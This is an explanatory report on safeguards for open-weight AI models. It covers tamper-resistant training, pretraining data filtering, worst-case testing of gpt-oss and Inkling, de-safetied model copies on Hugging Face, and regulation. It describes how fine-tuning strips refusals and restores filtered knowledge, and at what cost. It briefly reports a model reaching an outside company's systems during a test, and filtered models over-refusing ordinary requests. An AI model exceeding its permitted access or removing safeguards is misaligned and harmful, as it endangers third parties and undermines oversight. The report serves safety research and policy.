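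Tamirisa and colleagues have since narrowed their claims for TAR. The original paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the revised version refers to hundreds. The revision also cites the critique and thanks five of its authors. The team still argues that researchers can make progress on tamper resistance, and shows that extra training can fix particular weaknesses. However, a developer has to find and fix those weaknesses before release, and attackers can keep looking for new ones for as long as the model is in circulation.

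Other methods besides TAR have also done worse in outside tests than their developers claimed. Casper and colleagues report that developers often say their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues allow that a defence may be useful even if some attacks succeed, and they compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about tamper resistance could be just as specific, stating which changes to the model the developer tested, how much computing power the attacker had and how often the best attack succeeded.

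### What a higher cost is worth

If enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, the practical aim is to make tampering more expensive than it is worth to the attacker. Researchers usually measure a defence by the number of training steps needed to undo it, which can make it seem stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that makes an attack take ten times as long might therefore raise its cost from $5 to $50, which would deter very few people who wanted a dangerous model.

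Besides computing power, an attacker needs suitable training data and enough skill to notice when a run has failed and work out why. It is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that skill may become less of an obstacle. If an AI model can help with the engineering, a defence that relies on the work being difficult becomes much less effective.

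A defence that raised the cost of removing a model's refusals from $50 to $50,000 would stop most individuals from doing the work themselves. But if one group paid the $50,000 and 10,000 people downloaded the resulting model, the cost would be $5 per person. The defence therefore has to deter even the most determined group capable of removing the refusals, unless that group keeps its copy private.

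*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity at much lower cost. If fine-tuning costs $10,000 and another route costs $10, an attacker can still spend only $10 after a defense makes fine-tuning ten times as expensive.

Partial resistance is more useful when nobody is trying to defeat it. A hospital or school that fine-tunes a model on ordinary data will not run hundreds of trials to find the settings that most damage its refusals. CRL's lower score after benign fine-tuning and Booster's success against the weak attack suggest that defences can help such users. Developers could reasonably adopt a method that does little harm to the model's other abilities, even if it would barely slow a deliberate attacker.

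## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The training methods in the previous section are meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it has already learned. Some developers instead try to keep the model from learning it, by removing hazardous text from the pretraining data. If someone later removes the model's refusals, it will comply with dangerous requests but answer them badly.

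Unlearning, or removing knowledge after pretraining, has mostly failed. TAR's version for weapons knowledge, for example, seems to have hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and others without it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The final training stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructional and specialist text.

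The filter had two stages. It first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on relevant subjects. More than 91% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A classifier then checked the flagged documents to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

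O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. For their most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. For a more lenient version, they used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged in that stage, which suggests that the strict filter removed a great deal of harmless science.

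They saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Standard tests could miss subtler damage, though, and discarding harmless text may hurt larger models more. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filtering for quality rather than safety and found that large models trained for long enough benefit even from text usually considered poor.

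The team measured knowledge of biological threats with a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions. A model can score 46% just by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered one, but circuit breaking, which reroutes a model's internal activity, lowered scores further.

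Filtering withstood fine-tuning much better than circuit breaking did. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A hospital or school that adapts a filtered model might therefore weaken its refusals by accident, but is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge that way.

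A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

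The researchers point out that a model gives limited extra help in such cases because the person could have run the same search, though this applies less to troubleshooting.

The team also tried training models on false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to overcome than missing information. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

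### The cost of restoring what was removed

Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, arguing that nobody can reactivate a capability a model never learned. But an attacker can still teach the model that capability. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens in their attacks, about 1/1,800 of what the models saw in pretraining, and call this "not a very large amount". Casper described the work as a proof of concept in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025).

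Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. The data could cost far more, since O'Brien and colleagues note that their harmless stand-in data, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create. Hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble and take more expertise. Nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

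Sometimes the data left out of training is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

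The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially the larger models, but had little effect on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest.

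This is a serious problem for protein models because the sequences come from public databases. It may be less serious for chatbots, because the knowledge they lack includes laboratory techniques that nobody has collected in one file.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the way researchers measure durability. How fast a model learns depends partly on how its weights encode its behaviour, so two models can give identical outputs yet learn at different speeds. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a weight w gives the same output if w is rewritten as v/10. But when ordinary gradient descent adjusts v instead of w, each step changes w by only a hundredth as much. Measured by the number of training steps, the rewritten model would seem much more resistant to tampering.

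The paper reports that a change in how the weights represent the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, which takes little compute, makes it appear as resistant to tampering as the strictly filtered one. It concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once this is taken into account. That is a good reason to distrust step counts as a measure of resistance. At release, however, the filtered model still does badly on questions that the unfiltered one can often answer.

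### Results at different model sizes

Several studies in 2026 examined whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Most used a harmless subject to stand in for a dangerous one.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to prevent models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. An article about water-saving farms might contain one sentence about food-borne disease, and a token filter can hide that sentence while keeping the rest. They expressed the effect as a ratio:

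slowdown = C_filtered / C_ordinary

The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It grew with model size, and for the largest models it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

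Document filtering resisted fine-tuning less well than token removal. Restoring the largest model's medical performance took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found an advantage of more than tenfold over post-training defences. The two studies used different subjects, models and rival defences, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the size of document filtering's advantage is unsettled.

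In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics from models of up to 5 billion parameters. The effect on the removed subjects again grew with model size, while performance on other subjects barely fell. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, whereas larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge.

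The larger filtered models also resisted fine-tuning better, but part of this trend comes from the test's design. The attack used about half a million tokens at every model size, far fewer than in Deep Ignorance, so the larger the model, the smaller the attack was relative to its original training.

Roland and colleagues also propose an alternative to filtering. Their method trains a separate module for each sensitive subject, and the developer can delete a module before publishing the weights. From a single training run, a company could give vetted laboratories a model with the virology module and publish the model without it.

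*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression, which adjusts the weights between ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as one trained with filtering alone.

All of these models are much smaller than GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues warn that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they can learn more from each example. If so, the few hazardous documents that a filter misses would matter more as models grow, which could offset some of the gains seen so far.

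### Partial filtering and gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with little visible effect. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reused a CBRN filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The paper compares the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made those cuts. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

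Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of ineffective filtering. It is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because the two models were not a matched pair and about half of the biology data remained. Roland and colleagues show how much knowledge incomplete filtering can leave in a model. When only half of their training data carried subject labels, the filter missed sensitive text in the other half. The filtered models then predicted text on the subjects meant to be removed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. Models with removable modules did only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60%.

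Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data if halving that data did so little harm. But a serious attacker would look for the hazardous text that the CBRN filter removed, not for additional text on general biology.

Anthropic's published experiment had a modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed CBRN material and lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance:

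(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Other abilities did not fall significantly. However, the model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing but filter poorly. Their most accurate classifier on artificial documents needed too much compute to run on all of the training data, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by one that needed less. The resulting model did slightly better on CBRN questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect this happened because real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

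Developers rarely disclose enough to explain such differences. Stella Biderman of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune (2025) that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Outsiders usually can't find out how much text a company removed or how it checked the result.

Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and notes that the same filters can remove historical events or political views. If someone filters a public dataset this way, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing.

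### Knowledge and propensities

Casper and colleagues report in their survey of the research that filtering produces durable results when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche scientific topic or a simple tendency, such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for part of this pattern. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily learn it elsewhere, whereas writing an insult takes no special facts. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones, possibly because they had seen too little harmful text to recognise it. Filtering could fail on niche topics because a model may be able to work out the missing facts from closely related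 material.

A model ignorant of a subject might also fail to learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

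Rathi and Radford think the filtered models learn to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material. That ability is enough for a blanket refusal but not for finer distinctions. The same models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who filters out the whole subject of toxins could have similar trouble getting a model to explain how doctors treat a toxin but not how to produce it.

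### Which of the three kinds of request suit filtering

Weapons biology is the best candidate for filtering. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily deduce. The company still considers whether filtering works an open research question, because a capable model might re-derive some of what was removed.

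Filtering should work similarly for chemistry, but there is less evidence. Chen and colleagues report one score for all CBRN subjects, so their result doesn't show how well filtering works for chemical weapons alone. They also found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damages the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Filtering is of little use for knives and firearms, since the information is common in everyday text and easy to find without a model.

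Cyberattacks are a harder case because the skills overlap with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) labels hazardous text during training instead of deleting it. Harmless security knowledge was so close to the hazardous kind that its model tended to over-refuse unless the researchers added extra harmless examples from the field, which they had not needed for biology.

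Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge by their own measure, which was how well a model predicts cybersecurity research papers. But general code stayed in the training data, so a model could be poor at predicting those papers and still be good at finding flaws in a program. Filtering also cannot prevent a model from doing tasks where the prompt supplies the key information, which include some of the most worrying ones. For example, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into exploits.

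Removing known abuse images from the training data is necessary but may not be enough to prevent a model from generating sexual images of children, because it can combine what it learned from pictures of children and from adult sexual content. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

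Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, removed pictures of children from the training data and tested whether the models could still generate a child wearing glasses, a lawful substitute for abuse material. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would still leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of the usual size. The filtered models needed at most 12 prompts to produce the target image with high probability, although the children in the images looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

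Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection, and it could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives open-weight models no protection. The filtering also had side effects, such as making playgrounds harder to generate. An earlier project had removed all pictures of people, and its researchers could not get the model to draw any, but few users would want an image generator that can't draw people.

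The experiment shows that removing one of two concepts from the training data is a weak barrier when the filter misses some examples or the attacker can fine-tune the model. Because a child wearing glasses is an imperfect substitute for illegal content, the experiment can't show exactly how hard it would be to produce illegal images.

Filtering is even less promising for written sexual material about minors. Producing it takes no specialist knowledge, so it is more like toxic language than virology. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities, filtering would do little to prevent it, and an open-weight text model would have to rely on its refusals.

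## Release decisions and modified copies in circulation

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that someone will remove its refusals. OpenAI made that assumption when it tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, and Thinking Machines did the same with Inkling in July 2026. Both companies decided to publish, largely because comparable open models were already available.

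### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by counting how often a model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's tests, object that this count describes only the version the developer releases. They made altered copies of gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI kept those copies private. One refused almost nothing, and others were also as capable in biology or cybersecurity as the team could make them. The copies represent what an attacker could achieve who had technical skill, suitable data and a seven-figure computing budget but could not build such a model from scratch.

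OpenAI asked whether this attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a level in its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The table compares the altered biology model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three leading open models of the time: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

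| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from the three |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, averaged | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

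The unaltered gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them, so its score did not measure what it knew. The altered copy beat the experts' score of about 20%. On the two tests of lab protocols, every model scored below the level that OpenAI had set from experts' scores. The main ability still missing was therefore working out why an experiment failed, which is one of the most important abilities for a novice trying to make a weapon.

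Removing refusals made no difference in the cybersecurity tests because the original model had never refused them. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, so ordinary progress in AI agents would probably raise their scores.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered copies fell short of High capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

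### How much the comparisons prove

For the biology tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that also rarely refused and that the public could not use. Wallace and colleagues treat this version as an upper limit on what someone could get by jailbreaking the public o3 or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. Most attackers would have got less, so the comparison probably understates how much gpt-oss added.

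The o3 model was also close to the High level, so a model weaker than o3 could still be near it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations.

In its comparison with other open models, OpenAI probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them, because it did not fine-tune them for harm and tested most of them without web browsing.

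The assessment of gpt-oss also depended on which models it was compared with. SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and once the company added them to the comparison, gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance, even though it had not become any safer.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the tests, because repeating them would have taken a lot of resources. It received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight of those, including five of the six METR considered most urgent.

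The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise. It also did not consider the risk that a biology start-up could retrain the model heavily for its own work and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account and had a reference to an earlier draft removed.

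METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High capability, though the company said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with other models but not how close it came to a result that would have stopped the release.

### Inkling's release assessment

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release. The company altered copies of Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests. The altered copies offered no new uplift on CBRN and cyber tasks and performed about as well as existing open models.

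Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's policy on model behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on self-harm and child safety.
- FAR.AI tested for dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities.
- Apollo Research looked for deception, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

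According to Thinking Machines, none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than its rivals'.

The company also considered whether the model might make existing capabilities easier to use. Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text, and its developer promotes it as easy to customise. An attacker might prefer such a model to an equally capable one that accepts only text. Considering ease of use improves on OpenAI's approach, which compared models' risk only by their test scores.

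But Thinking Machines published less evidence. Its model card gives refusal scores for the released version but no CBRN or cyber scores for the variants, so readers can't check the company's judgement that they were "comparable". The variants may also have been a milder test than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes them as optimised to comply, whereas OpenAI also tried to make its copies better at the dangerous tasks.

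The card acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. It advises businesses to add filters, but anyone misusing a downloaded copy can leave them out.

Neither developer reports testing its altered copies on sexual material involving children. A capability test would reveal little here because writing such material takes no specialist knowledge.

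### Small steps that add up

Both companies relied on marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds to what is already available. This is a reasonable measure, since a model that gives attackers nothing new does little to help them. Its weakness is that every release changes the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

Suppose the best open model scores b on a test of dangerous ability, and developers treat an increase of up to t points as immaterial. After n releases that each use the full allowance, the best score is

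b + n × t

If b is 30 and t is 3, seven releases can raise the score to 51. If models became seriously dangerous at 50, the seven developers have together crossed that level, though each could truthfully say that its own model added almost nothing. A smaller t would slow this, but the tests' margins of error limit how small t can be. Wallace and colleagues report margins several points wide on some of their tests.

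They acknowledged the problem, warning that a series of releases could push open models to high or critical capability without any single large step. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, meaning the total danger a model poses regardless of what else is available. Thinking Machines likewise calls a finding of no marginal advance "important but not sufficient", although its published reasons for releasing Inkling are mostly about whether it makes such an advance.

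In cybersecurity, the marginal-risk claim that a new model is "no worse than existing open models" became a much weaker assurance within a year. In August 2025, the existing open models could not complete a simulated network attack without hints. In July 2026, the month of Inkling's release, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts.

The least careful developer can also raise the baseline for everyone else. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's comparison a "moving target", tied to the company's own framework and made without outside oversight. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The next developer could then include those models in its baseline.

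### Does withholding one model help?

The usual reply is that withholding a single model achieves little. If equally capable models are available, attackers will use those instead, and the developer gives up the benefits of release for nothing. If, for example, 95% of the attackers who would have used the withheld model can do just as well with another, withholding it prevents only 5% of the harm that attackers would have done with it.

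This is a strong argument about one developer's choice, but it applies to the benefits of release too. A hospital or university can also switch to another open model, so withholding one harms legitimate users less than its developer might suggest. The case for release depends on how the new model differs from its rivals. It is good if the model is better at translating medical records but no better at virology, and weaker if the model's main advantage is writing exploits.

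The argument is also much weaker when applied to a whole industry. Each of ten developers could reason that holding back is pointless because the other nine will publish, and all ten would then publish. If they had all agreed to wait, attackers would have had no equivalent model to switch to. An absolute limit could prevent this, but only if most capable developers observed it. A company that stopped alone after its rivals had exceeded the limit would give up the benefits of publishing and prevent little harm.

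### Altered copies on Hugging Face

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can publish altered versions. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on the site a year earlier, so the labelled models might have been roughly 3% of the total.

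The number is a poor measure of danger. Uploaders choose the labels, and nobody checks that an altered model complies with harmful requests or still gives competent answers. Some of the models may be small and know little. The count can include the same altered model several times in different file formats, and it may miss others that have no revealing label. Even an accurate label does not show that anyone has used the model to do harm.

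A few capable copies could matter more than thousands of weak ones. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic research in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version of the model without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the platform removed an altered model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models advertised for similar purposes remained, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one.

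Part of the difficulty is the word "designed". A general-purpose model that has lost its refusals will help with malware, but also with everything else, so its uploader can say that nobody designed it for crime. The policy is stricter about child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, uploaders must take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that people will use their content to generate either. Someone who removes a text model's refusals and then uploads it has arguably increased that risk.

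The platform can also restrict models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets out no criteria or process. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains in *Hugging Face* that a partner company scans uploads for code that could damage the user's device. A model could pass that scan and still answer harmful questions.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that altered models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, as 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. The developer of a tool for removing refusals claims that most demand comes from researchers, but this is hard to verify because a download doesn't show what the user intends. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

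Woodward also told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering ready-made copies to everyone. Taking down copies might stop someone who can download a file but can't retrain a model, though it would barely affect a capable group.

### What governments ask

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order prohibits using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for publishing models.

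The text does not mention open weights, but three people familiar with the resulting framework said it would exempt them (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency 新华网, gives a similar account and adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities jump. These descriptions rest on unnamed sources because the White House had still not published the framework on September 10, after finalising it in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

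If they are accurate, the exemption covers the models for which early review would be most useful, because a developer can't recall published weights. A company can still fix or withdraw a closed model after the government finds a problem. The threshold also depends only on cyber capability, so even a closed model would not come under review for its capability in biology, the field in which gpt-oss came closest to OpenAI's limit.

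The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose this risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights.

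A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recommends the same core safety measures for open and closed models. Because a developer can hardly monitor an open model once it is published, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model. The code does not establish how much remaining risk is acceptable.

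### Should reviews include open models?

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University, argues for including them. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached an outside company's systems during a security test because a testing contractor had misconfigured it. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing its weights should exempt the new model from tests that the government considers important for closed models.

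One objection is that testing an open model is pointless because attackers will remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. OpenAI's study suggests a better answer, testing a copy without refusals. This shows the reviewer what an attacker could do with the model, and the result depends much less on how durable the safeguards are.

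Cost is a more serious objection. OpenAI had the staff, computing power and advanced in-house training tools to simulate an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which a university or small start-up could not do. Requiring such a study for every open release would therefore favour the largest companies. Stan makes a related complaint about the White House framework in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), noting that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Those developers cannot easily prepare for rules that only their larger rivals have seen.

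Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. A small model that scores far below existing ones on a few inexpensive tests could be released immediately, and only a model near the frontier would need a worst-case study. This addresses much of the concern about cost, because few small organisations can train a frontier model. Someone would still have to set the boundaries between tiers and lower them if small models became more capable.

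Developers could also be required to test how well a model's refusals withstand tampering. A simple pass mark would achieve little at present. In the TamperBench study, attackers could get largely compliant and detailed answers from all 21 models, so a strict pass mark would have blocked every model and a lenient one would have made vulnerable models look safe. The full search also took 360 trials per model, which would be extremely expensive for a 975-billion-parameter model like Inkling.

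Requiring developers to report test results makes more sense. They could state which kinds of tampering they tried, what each cost, and how much dangerous ability the altered model had. A separate figure for benign fine-tuning would help hospitals and schools judge whether their own training is likely to weaken refusals.

### Staged release

Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A developer might first let a limited group use the model through an API, then open monitored access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. The company could also offer fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and withdraw access. Defenders would gain time to repair their systems and build tools. Thinking Machines cites the example of the winners of a US government competition, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

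Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. Vetted researchers could still do many kinds of work this way without the developer losing control of the weights. But it would not suit a hospital that cannot send patient records to another company, and a researcher who needs to inspect the model's internal activity would need special access from the developer.

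Thinking Machines acknowledges that the proposal does not yet include criteria for what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. Without such criteria, a stage may only briefly delay a release that the company has already decided on. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, which gave its security partners some time to prepare, though many organisations would need longer to update their software.

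### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

MacCarthy wants the government to be able to ban open models that fail their assessments, and to enforce the ban through platforms such as Hugging Face and the companies that rent out computing power. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who objects that people share published weights around the world in minutes, so a US ban would mainly stop law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this objection to arguments against gun control and replies that a law can make something harder to get without eliminating it.

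The reply is more convincing for large models than for small ones. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, so many people would have to rent the hardware. A small model can run on a home computer, without a cloud company. Cloud companies would also have to find out which models their customers were running, which would worry those who chose open weights for privacy. Foreign hosts are another obstacle, so MacCarthy wants the US to seek an agreement with China.

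Duties on hosts would be easier to justify for some kinds of model than for others. Nobody has a legitimate need for a model altered to produce sexual images of children, so a site can remove one as soon as it has convincing evidence. But security professionals need models that write exploits, and a rule against every copy with weakened refusals would obstruct them as well as criminals. It would also cover models that lost some of their refusals through benign fine-tuning.

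Hosts could easily enforce a rule based on labels, but uploaders could evade it just as easily by describing their models differently. Hosts could instead run a standard set of harmful requests on the most capable or most downloaded models. This would take far less work than testing every model, but hosts would still need a policy for models that refused almost nothing.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, favours looking for a compromise between models that developers fully control and copies with almost no restrictions. One possibility is for hosts to give altered versions of the most capable models only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Özcan and colleagues suggest something similar for the weights of future high-risk models. A security firm could then get access after some paperwork, but an independent researcher without an employer to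 vouch for them might not, and a single approved user could still leak the file.
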